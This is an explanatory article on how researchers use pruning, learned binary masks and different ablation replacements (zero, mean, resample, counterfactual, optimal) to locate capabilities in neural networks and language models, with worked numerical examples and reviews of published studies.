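# Pruning and masking as tools for locating capabilities in neural networks

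## Masks, ablation and the parts of a network

Pruning means removing parts of a neural network after training. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. Researchers use pruning to study how networks work. They switch off chosen parts, run the network on a task, and use its failures to work out which parts the task depended on. A mask is the list of which parts stay on and which are switched off.

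Ablation experiments have a long history in brain research, where scientists damage neural tissue in a controlled way and then test what the animal can still do. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to image classifiers in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Artificial networks are easier to study this way than brains because an experimenter can reach every part and reverse any damage.

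### What there is to switch off

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one value in the calculation influences another, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The list passes through a series of layers that each add to it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

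Two kinds of component write into the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a weighted mix of their information. A feed-forward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) works on each token separately. It expands the token's list into a much longer one, passes every entry through a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron.

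Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum. Without the normalization steps it is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the embedding and each Attn term is itself the sum of what that layer's heads put out. This additive form makes transformers well suited to removal experiments, because switching off a head deletes one term and leaves a calculation that still runs. The remaining terms do not all keep their old values, though. Every later component reads the stream that the missing head used to write to.

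The number of parts in a network depends on how finely it is divided. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) examines Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons. In total, the model has 1,024 heads, about 352,000 feed-forward neurons and about seven billion weights. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, says that about two-thirds of a model's weights are in the feed-forward layers. Layers, heads, neurons and weights do not necessarily correspond to separate functions. Single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez and colleagues explain, so switching one off can affect several behaviours at once.

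Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or solved mathematics problems.

### A layer with four weights

A unit is any part of a network that a mask can switch off, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a connection between components. The mask holds one digit per unit, 1 for keep and 0 for remove. The subnetwork is what remains after masking, with the kept weights unchanged. Inverting the mask gives the complement, which is the network with the subnetwork removed. Sparsity is the share of units removed, and density is the share kept. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution and observing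 how the output changes.

A layer with two inputs, p and q, and two neurons, A and B, has four weights. The mask below removes one of them.

| Weight | Value | Mask | In the subnetwork | In the complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p to A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| q to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p to B | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| q to B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Sparsity is 25% and density 75%. With p = 1 and q = 2, the full layer gives A = 3 + 2 = 5 and B = −2 + 8 = 6. The subnetwork gives A = 5 and B = 8, and the complement gives A = 0 and B = −2, so at this stage their outputs add up to those of the full layer. But a feed-forward layer then applies a non-linear function. The original transformer uses ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The complement now outputs zero on both neurons, although its one weight lowers B from 8 to 6 in the full layer. The output of a set of units on its own therefore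 has to be measured separately from the effect of removing it on the rest of the network.

This ablation replaces the missing weight with zero. Other experiments use an average or a value from a different input, and the results can differ. The choice of unit also matters. If the units are neurons, removing B means switching off both of its incoming weights, which is how Meyes and colleagues removed neurons. Four weights allow 16 masks, and two neurons allow 4. The 1,024 heads of Llama-7B allow 2 to the power of 1,024, a number with 309 digits, so nobody can find the best mask by trying them all.

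Some current models use only part of their weights at a time, even when no researcher has masked the rest. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small gating network picks a few sub-networks for each token. Barolo gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates roughly 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. The selection changes from token to token, whereas the masks researchers use to locate capabilities usually stay fixed for all inputs in an experiment.

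### Compression and localization

The smaller of the two networks that Meyes and colleagues studied illustrates how engineers and researchers use pruning differently. It recognized handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer, which they removed one at a time. Removing neuron 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while removing neuron 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, with by far the largest drop on the digit 1. Removing neuron 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with drops of more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5.

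Compression removes whatever a network can do without across all its tasks. Localization is a search for the parts that one task needs, and the resulting subnetwork may be useless for every other task. An engineer who wants a smaller network will therefore pick neuron 6, because hardly anything depends on it, while a researcher who wants to know how the network recognizes a 1 will pick neuron 19.

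Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, state the aim of localization as an optimization problem: find the smallest part G′ of a network G such that

L_T(G′) ≤ L_T(G) + ε,

where L_T is the loss (the amount of error) on task T and ε is a small allowance. Let T cover everything the network is for, and the same line describes compression. One of their tasks consists of sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 43. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they removed 93.8% of the attention heads, in the sense of overwriting their output with values from a different prompt, and the remainder still got 99.2% of the test right. Nothing in the objective protected GPT-2's performance on any other kind of sentence.

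No compression test covers everything a network does. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compares twelve public models after pruning to a density of 0.7, and the capability that suffers most differs from one model series to another. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), pruned models often kept their scores on tasks with a fixed set of answer options but frequently failed when they had to write the answer out. Testing a network only on multiple-choice questions can therefore make parts that it needs for writing seem unnecessary.

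Some methods combine localization with compression. Causal Attribution Pruning, from *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), measures how much each attention head contributes to performance on a task, then uses the measurements to decide which weights to remove. It beat Wanda, a standard compression method, in most comparisons at 10–20% sparsity, but it failed on certain architectures at high sparsity.

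### What counts as having a capability

To locate a capability, researchers first have to define what counts as having it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that any test needs a set of queries and a condition for success on each. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, add a threshold: the average score over a distribution of queries and prompts has to clear a baseline and stay above it under small changes of wording. For masking, then, a capability is success above a stated level, on a stated set of inputs, by a stated measure. Researchers define capabilities the same way when they study circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuit research equates the capability with a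 dataset of queries, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

These choices determine what a researcher can find with a mask. Harding and Sharadin use the example of adding positive two-digit integers. There are 90 such numbers, which gives 8,100 possible questions. A researcher might test a model on all of them, count an answer as right only if every digit is right, require 95% accuracy, look for the smallest subnetwork that passes, and report it as the location of "addition".

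A subnetwork found by fitting a mask to two-digit sums has to add units, add tens and carry, but it never has to add two hundreds digits, and there is evidence that models use largely different neurons for that. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied three-digit sums, mostly without carries, in four open models. While a model worked on 347 + 231, they gave the neurons they had linked to the units digit the values those neurons have during 261 + 512. In their illustration, the answer changes from 578 to 573, taking its units digit from the second sum and keeping its other digits. On Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition problems for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, so the separation is only partial. A mask fitted to two-digit sums could still discard many of the hundreds neurons and pass its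 test, leaving a subnetwork that cannot work out 347 + 231.

Long carries raise the same difficulty. In 999,999 + 1, a carry passes through every digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) treats resolving such carries as a separate sub-task, located in its own part of the small models it examines, but two-digit sums barely test this sub-task.

Whether a subnetwork has a capability depends as much on the required score and how answers are scored as on the inputs. In 55% of two-digit sums, the units digits add up to 9 or less, so nothing carries into the tens. An otherwise intact subnetwork that can't carry from units to tens scores 55%. It has the capability if the required score is 50% but not if it is 95%, in which case the mask has to keep more neurons. If only the units digit of the answer counted, the mask could remove the tens neurons too.

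A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the term to psychological testing. Construct validity matters for masks because a search for the smallest subnetwork will drop everything the test doesn't measure. A model might even have passed the test by memorizing the answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, stress that the same score can come from quite different internal processes, and that failing a test does not necessarily prove a model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin build that second point into their definition, which says that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An ablated model may fail at sums because it can no longer add, or because it no longer treats the prompt as a sum. A definition based only on success would count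 both as a loss of the capability.

### Scoring units and learning a mask

Researchers cannot try every mask, so some score each unit by its importance to the task, then remove the top scorers to see whether the task fails. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons with this type of score but swapped the neurons' values instead of removing them. In their method, a neuron scores high when its activity is similar across sums that share a step, such as 7 + 1 in the units place, and different across sums that do not. They kept the neurons above a cut-off, which the score does not determine, and tried seven cut-offs between 0.4 and 1.0. The resulting groups were large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to at least one digit group.

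Scores usually take little computation, but scoring each unit separately can miss what units do together. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Meyes and colleagues found signs of this in their digit classifier, where removing a pair of neurons did more damage than the two single removals added together.

The alternative is to learn the mask directly. Haider and colleagues attach an adjustable value between 0 and 1 to each unit and tune all the values at once with gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. The objective rewards good performance on the task and penalizes every unit that stays on. At the end, each value becomes 0 or 1. This method judges units in combination, which scoring them individually cannot do. It also gives the search more freedom, and Haider and colleagues warn that under some kinds of ablation the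 search may combine the available parts into a new solution that the intact network never used. Greedy methods fall between the two families. They remove one connection at a time and check performance on the task after each removal, which requires a great many runs of the model.

### From breakdown to location

If one of these methods finds a small set of units and removing them breaks the capability, what can we conclude about where the capability is located?

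On the interventionist view of causation that Millière and Buckner set out, one thing directly causes another if some intervention on it would change the other while everything else stays fixed. If ablating a unit breaks a capability, that is evidence of this kind of causation, whereas a correlation between the unit's activity and a task is not. To localize a capability is to make the stronger claim that it depends on a small, identifiable set of units. Deleting the embedding h_0 from the sum above makes addition fail, along with everything else the model does, but nobody would conclude that addition is located in the embedding. Neuron 12 of the digit classifier is a harder case, since four digits depend on it heavily and several others hardly at all. It is difficult to say what an experiment must show, beyond the breakdown itself, to support a claim about location.

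## How a binary mask is learned by gradient descent

A network with n units has 2^n possible masks. Gradient descent searches them by adjusting the numbers that control the mask while the network's own weights stay frozen. The gradient for each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly, and each step moves the number a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all n units at once.

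Each entry in a binary mask is either 0 or 1, so gradient descent cannot adjust it in small steps. Suppose each unit has an adjustable score, and the mask keeps the unit if its score is zero or more. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the mask, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the threshold, the entry jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient is undefined. Some methods keep the hard threshold and use a substitute gradient. Others let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training and force them to 0 or 1 at the end.

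### Thresholded scores and the straight-through estimator

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, kept the hard threshold. They worked with BERT, a language model from Google, and gave each weight they masked its own score. Let w be a frozen weight and m its mask digit. The network then computes with the effective weight v = m × w, and the chain rule gives

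∂L/∂m = ∂L/∂v × ∂v/∂m = ∂L/∂v × w.

The gradient for a mask digit is therefore the weight times the gradient for the effective weight, which standard training software already computes. What is left is the step from the digit back to the score s, where the true derivative is zero. The straight-through estimator puts 1 in its place, as though digit and score were the same number. With step size η, the update is

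s ← s − η × w × ∂L/∂v.

If a weight is 0.8 and the gradient for its effective weight is 0.5, the gradient for the digit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.04. A score of 0.03 drops to −0.01, and the next pass runs without the weight. This direction makes sense because the loss rises with the effective weight, and removal lowers the effective weight from 0.8 to 0. For a weight of −0.8 with the same effective-weight gradient, the score would go up. A removed weight can return because its effective weight still has a gradient at 0.

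Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, object that this gradient is biased because it ignores the threshold. It treats a score of 5 the same as a score of 0.01, although only the second is close to changing the mask. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero, then masked them to find the parts behind simple tasks such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They apply the hard threshold in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the threshold. They also keep every score between −1 and 1 so that none can drift too far from the threshold.

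### Random masks with the Gumbel-sigmoid

Another approach makes each digit the outcome of a weighted coin toss and learns the weighting. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used it to look for separate modules inside trained networks. A weight with score s stays on with probability σ(s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At each training step they draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1 and compute

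x = σ((s − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

Each mask digit is 1 if the continuous value x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The random term in x is distributed so that, at any temperature τ, a digit with score s is 1 with probability σ(s). The backward pass uses the gradient of x in place of the digit's, so the temperature affects only the size of the updates to the score.

Csordás and colleagues start every weight with a 0.9 probability of being kept, which means a score of about 2.2. With τ = 1, drawing U₁ = U₂ = 0.5 makes the random term zero, so x is 0.9 and the weight stays on. Drawing U₁ = 0.01 and U₂ = 0.8 makes the random term about 3.0, so x is about 0.30 and the network runs that step without the weight. Because one draw gives a noisy gradient, they usually sample four to eight masks and apply each to a different part of the batch.

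The mask is binary because a continuous mask could rescale the weights. A mask value of 0.5 would turn a weight of 0.8 into 0.4, a value it did not have after training. With enough such changes, the network could compute a different function and would no longer be a part of the original network.

To remove weights that are unnecessary for the task, Csordás and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of all scores. The penalty pushes every score down at the same rate, so a weight survives only if the gradient of the task loss pushes its score up enough to offset this. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability of being kept is above 0.5.

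### The hard concrete distribution and the L0 penalty

A more direct penalty is the L0 norm of the mask, which counts the entries that are not zero and therefore the units that stay on. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the entries and so shrinks all of them, while L0 penalizes large and small nonzero values equally. Because L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient either. Louizos and colleagues solved this by making the mask values random and penalizing the expected count, which changes smoothly.

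They draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

x = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + s) / β),

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2x − 0.1)).

The first line gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the mask value z can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The score s is the location of the distribution and β is its temperature. Here are five draws for s = 0 and β = 2/3.

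| u | x | 1.2x − 0.1 | Mask value z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The mask value is 0 whenever x is at most 1/12, which happens when u is at most 1/(1 + 11^(2/3)), or about 0.168. By symmetry it is 1 with the same probability, and it lies strictly in between the remaining 66% of the time. The expected L0 penalty adds up each unit's probability of not being zero:

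λ × Σ σ(s + β log 11).

λ is the strength of the penalty. A unit with s = 0 has a penalty of 0.832λ, and lowering its score reduces the penalty. One drawback is that a draw cut off at 0 or 1 gives the score no gradient from the task, which happens in about a third of draws at s = 0.

Later papers do not all mean the same thing by the hard concrete distribution. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use the same form as Louizos and colleagues on a frozen BERT. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, who mask the connections between components, apply the temperature only to the random part:

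x = σ((2/3) × log(u/(1 − u)) + s).

At s = 0, the mask value is now exactly 0 in about 2.7% of draws and exactly 1 in another 2.7%. The same constant of 2/3 therefore leaves about 95% of values fractional instead of 66%.

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the randomness and set each mask value to 1.2σ(s) − 0.1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The value is a fraction for any score s between about −2.4 and 2.4. This is harmless in compression, where the weights are trained together with the mask and each fraction can be multiplied into its weight. On a frozen network, fractions would bring back the rescaling that Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out, so locating a capability requires rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 at the end.

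### Sharpening the mask without randomness

Continuous sparsification does without random draws. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, who also searched for modules, took it from work on pruning by Savarese and colleagues and applied it to frozen networks. The mask value is

m = σ(β × s),

where β now multiplies the score and grows after each pass through the training data, up to 200. With β = 1, scores of 0.05 and −0.05 give nearly equal mask values of 0.51 and 0.49. At β = 20 they give 0.73 and 0.27, and at β = 200 they give 0.99995 and 0.00005. Replacing the curve with a hard threshold at the end then changes almost nothing. The network does run on rescaled weights early in training, but it has to give them up as β grows.

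With any of these penalties, the researcher sets a price per unit and finds out afterwards how many units survive. Bhaskar and colleagues set the sparsity instead. If S is the current sparsity and T the target, they add the Lagrangian term

λ₁(T − S) + λ₂(T − S)²

to the loss. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to make the total small, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to make it large. As long as the mask keeps too many units, T − S is positive and λ₁ grows, so the price of keeping a unit rises until the mask gives way. If the mask overshoots the target, λ₁ falls again. On GPT-2 they raised T gradually from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually ended slightly below the target, so they sometimes set T to 1.1, a sparsity that no mask can reach, to get very sparse masks.

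### What the researcher has to choose

All of these methods leave several decisions to the researcher.

| Study | Unit | Control of mask size | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Weight | None | Fixed threshold on the score |
| Csordás and colleagues | Weight | Penalty on the sum of scores | Keep if probability is above 0.5 |
| Lepori and colleagues | Weight | Penalty of 10⁻⁸ per kept weight | Keep if score is above 0 |
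| Bhaskar and colleagues | Connection | Target sparsity | Threshold that gives the desired sparsity |
| Gao and colleagues | Neuron or channel | Penalty per kept unit, tuned for each task | Cut at the size that reaches a target loss |

When several weights share one mask digit, their gradients add up. Suppose two weights leading into a neuron have digit gradients of 0.4 and −0.5. If each weight has its own digit, the first weight's score falls and the second's rises. If the neuron has a single digit, the gradients sum to −0.1, so the neuron's score rises and both weights stay. For the 72 BERT weight matrices that Cao and colleagues masked, a mask would need 72 digits with one per matrix, 55,296 with one per neuron, and about 42 million with one per weight. Csordás and colleagues prefer to mask individual weights because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights.

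If the objective is the task loss plus a penalty λ for each unit kept, then removing any one unit from the best mask would raise the task loss by at least λ. A higher λ gives a smaller mask by dropping units that help only a little, but setting it too high can make the search fail. When Gao and colleagues tried hard concrete masks for training sparse models from scratch, strong penalties often switched off every weight, and learning stopped. Cao and colleagues leave the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training and raise it over the next half. Zhao and colleagues use no penalty, so if a weight doesn't affect the task loss, its mask value gets no gradient and stays where it started. Such a weight's presence in the final mask is not evidence that the task depends on it.

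The mask's starting values also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues tried initial sparsities from 1% to 95% on four tasks. Starting with 95% of the weights off gave poor results, which they attribute to losing most of what BERT had learned in pretraining. Starting at 3–10% generally worked. Performance fell again at 1%, and they suggest that a mask this full is hard to adapt. Using the same settings with different random starting values, Bhaskar and colleagues got masks that performed about equally well but only partly overlapped.

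Rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 is harmless if training has already driven them there, as Csordás and colleagues found in their networks. If many values remain in the middle, the threshold determines which units are included in the subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues search for the threshold that gives the sparsity they want, and it usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. Gao and colleagues found that the number of units left at the end of training sometimes differed substantially from the number needed to reach their target loss, so they search for that number separately. They then rescale and shift the network's final outputs to improve its calibration, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is principled.

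Researchers also have to choose among the masks that different settings produce. Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for each trained network and function, using about 2,448 GPU-hours. From the masks that reached 90% accuracy on their target function, they picked the one whose removal hurt that function most relative to another function. They chose the mask using validation data and reported results on separate test data, which guards against lucky picks. But the procedure is still biased towards masks that behave like separate modules, so a clean separation found this way is stronger evidence that such a mask exists than that a typical search would find it.

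### Learned masks against attribution scores

Attribution methods also use gradients, but they rank units, and the researcher keeps the top ones. The simplest attribution score for setting a weight to zero is the weight times the effective-weight gradient, the same product that drives the straight-through update. An attribution method computes this product once, with the whole network switched on, whereas mask learning recomputes it at every step with the current mask applied. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* draws a similar distinction for masks over a model's inputs.

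 In mask learning, that 2025 survey explains, gradients train the mask and do not themselves serve as the scores.

The difference between attribution and a learned mask matters when two units do the same job. If the task fails only when both are off, the loss can be written as (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the units' mask values. The gradient for a is −(1 − b), which is zero when b is 1. Attribution therefore gives both units a score of zero, and a researcher who removes the lowest-scoring units removes both. If the mask is learned instead, with a penalty of 0.1 for each unit left on, the task loss's gradient for a grows in magnitude as b falls. Training ends with one unit on and the other off, for a total loss of 0.1, compared with 1 when both are off. Small random differences determine which unit stays on.

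In an early comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues tested learned masks and attribution on GPT-2, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when the two agree exactly. With 200 examples and 96.6% of the connections removed, the learned mask matched the full model more closely, with a divergence of 0.25 versus 3.47 for attribution. However, the mask took 46 minutes to learn, compared with 21 seconds for attribution.

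*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, on which attribution and mask learning did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition built on the benchmark.

Gao and colleagues report a much clearer win for learned masks. In an appendix, they compare their method with keeping the units that rank highest by gradient attribution, and the learned masks reach every target loss with far fewer units. Tuning contributed to this result. They ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, and the early ones gave poor masks. They also tried hard concrete masks but could not beat their own method. The comparison measures only how many units each method keeps.

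Attribution methods have also improved. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes only how the benchmark's two best attribution methods compute their gradients, and reports good results for connections between large components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated tokens. The head ranks 7th in importance under direct intervention but 27th under attribution, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Correcting for the curvature of the loss moves it up to 12th and raises the overlap between the two methods' top 20 heads from 95% to 100%.

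In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns attribution scores does better on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark than masks learned with either a gradually sharpened sigmoid or the hard concrete distribution. The paper also criticizes one of the benchmark's measures, which averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. Values far above 1 at some sizes can hide failures at others, and large circuits dominate the average. A random ranking whose faithfulness climbs from 0 to 1 as density goes from 50% to 100% scores about 0.25, whereas perfect faithfulness at every density below 1% would add only 0.01.

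## What is put in place of a removed part

Removing a unit always means replacing its output with another value, because later components still need a number in its place. A mask specifies which units to remove, but not what values replace their outputs. The weight masks in the previous section use zero, while Haider and colleagues use values from a different prompt. The choice of replacement can determine whether a unit looks essential or useless.

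### The available replacements

Zero ablation sets a unit's value to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's value on a second input, which matches the original except in the detail the task depends on. For example, researchers change the names in sentences about one person giving something to another. In sentences where the model must supply a later year, they make the first year end in 01, so that almost any continuation is valid. Resample ablation picks the second input at random from the reference set, although some papers use "resample ablation" and "counterfactual ablation" interchangeably. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance.

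Suppose a downstream unit computes ReLU(n + x − 4), where n and x are the values of two earlier units. The value of n is always 4, while x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the intact network outputs x. Zeroing n changes the output to ReLU(x − 4), which is zero on every input, even though n never varies and carries no information about x. Mean ablation replaces n with its mean, 4, so the output does not change. The table gives the average squared error in the output when n or x is ablated.

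| Ablation | Error from ablating n | Error from ablating x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean | 0 | 1/12 |
| Resample | 0 | 1/6 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1/12 |

Judged by zero ablation, n and x are equally important. By the other three, only x matters.

Mean ablation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a unit z is −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, and the next unit computes ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|. The output is always 1. Replacing z with its mean of 0, a value z never takes, changes the output to 0. Replacing z with −1 or 1 would leave the output unchanged, and optimal ablation would find one of these values. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant for squared error if the later computation is linear in the ablated value, but neural networks are mostly far from linear.

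### Missing information and false information

A replacement can harm the network's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the original value carried about the input. Spoofing introduces false information. The new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining values and produce a state that never occurred in training.

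In one example, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability one to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component's information about the actual input is missing in both cases, so the difference in loss is entirely due to spoofing, in which the replacement value carries false information about the input.

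To measure importance, they argue, one should count the deletion and keep spoofing as small as possible. Let M(X) be the model's normal output on an input X, and M(X, a) its output when the component has the fixed value a. Optimal ablation uses

a* = the a that minimizes the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)),

where L is the loss and the average runs over the inputs for the task. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. Drawing the replacement at random gives an average of the losses for different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

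They tested these methods on GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, using the sentences about giving. For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant (optimal ablation), resampling did nearly six times as much, and mean ablation did three times as much. By their reasoning, most of the damage these three methods measure comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.91 with counterfactual ablation's, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

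The choice of replacement also affects how well a whole circuit appears to perform. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. When Li and Janson replaced the rest of the model using mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. They take this as a sign that the handmade circuit contained roughly the right parts and that the other ablations had made it look worse than it was.

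The circuit's success may instead come from the constants, which are fitted to make it succeed. The constant for a single GPT-2 head is a list of 64 numbers. It cannot convey anything about a particular input, but it could switch on a calculation that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms.

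### The dispute over zero ablation

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) defend zeroing in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, which introduces DiscoGP, an algorithm that learns masks over weights and connections together. They call pruning the most stringent way to disable a part because it removes all of the part's information, whereas values patched in from other inputs often keep traces of the original. They report that circuits found by patching fall to near-random accuracy when run alone, and that the model often still performs adequately without them. Earlier circuit researchers had found that zeroing gave noisy results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the circuits rather than to zeroing.

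Zero ablation does remove more information than counterfactual ablation. If only the names in a sentence change, the counterfactual replacement value still reflects everything the two sentences share, such as their grammar and the fact that a name comes next. Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation a partial ablation for this reason. The case for zero ablation over mean ablation is weaker. The mean is the same for every input, so it carries no more information than zero about which input the model is processing. But it does preserve what the reference inputs have in common. If they all come from one task, the mean may still give later components information about which task it is.

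In the ReLU example, the common part is the 4 that n supplies. A subnetwork without n can't produce x unless something else supplies the 4, so it doesn't work on its own. Zeroing n reveals this failure, which mean ablation hides by putting the 4 back. But the failure doesn't show that n helps distinguish one input from another. Zeroing also isn't always the harshest choice. If a unit's values average zero and the later calculation is linear, zeroing is the same as mean ablation and causes half the squared error of resampling.

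Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue against setting removed parts to zero. Activations and weights are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing them can push the network outside the range of states it was trained on. If performance then drops, the cause could be the loss of the unit or the zero itself. They consider the unit's mean value less harmful and its value from another input safe. Li and Janson are less sure that any replacement is safe in this sense. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so changing just one almost always creates a combination new to the network. Whether this matters depends on whether later components respond badly to it.

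Training with dropout can make zero a harmless replacement value. Dropout sets random units to zero during training, so the network learns to treat a zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages the network to spread each function over many units, which makes capabilities harder to locate. When a mask covers individual weights, zero often has no obvious alternative, and Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent of patching for weights.

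Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, removal, for experiments that answer different questions.

| Ablation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | Can the rest of the network do the task with no contribution from this unit, not even a constant one? |
| Mean | Does the task depend on how the unit's value varies around its average? |
| Resample | How much harm does it do if the unit's value belongs to an unrelated input? |
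| Counterfactual | Does the unit carry the detail in which the two matched inputs differ? |
| Optimal | How well can the rest do without any information from this unit about the input? |

### A language region, or a few outlier neurons?

Two papers that claim to have found a region responsible for language in a model rely on zero ablation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, reported a region with about 1% of a model's weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*. They further trained the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 on text in six languages. They scored each weight by the size of its value times its gradient, summed the scores across languages, and set the top-scoring weights to zero.

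The damage was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Zeroing the highest-scoring 3% of weights raised the smaller model's perplexity on Arabic from 6.8 to about 127,000. Zeroing a random 3% raised it only to 7.9, and zeroing the lowest-scoring 3% had almost no effect. Zeroing the highest-scoring weights was just as destructive in other languages, including ones not used in the scoring.

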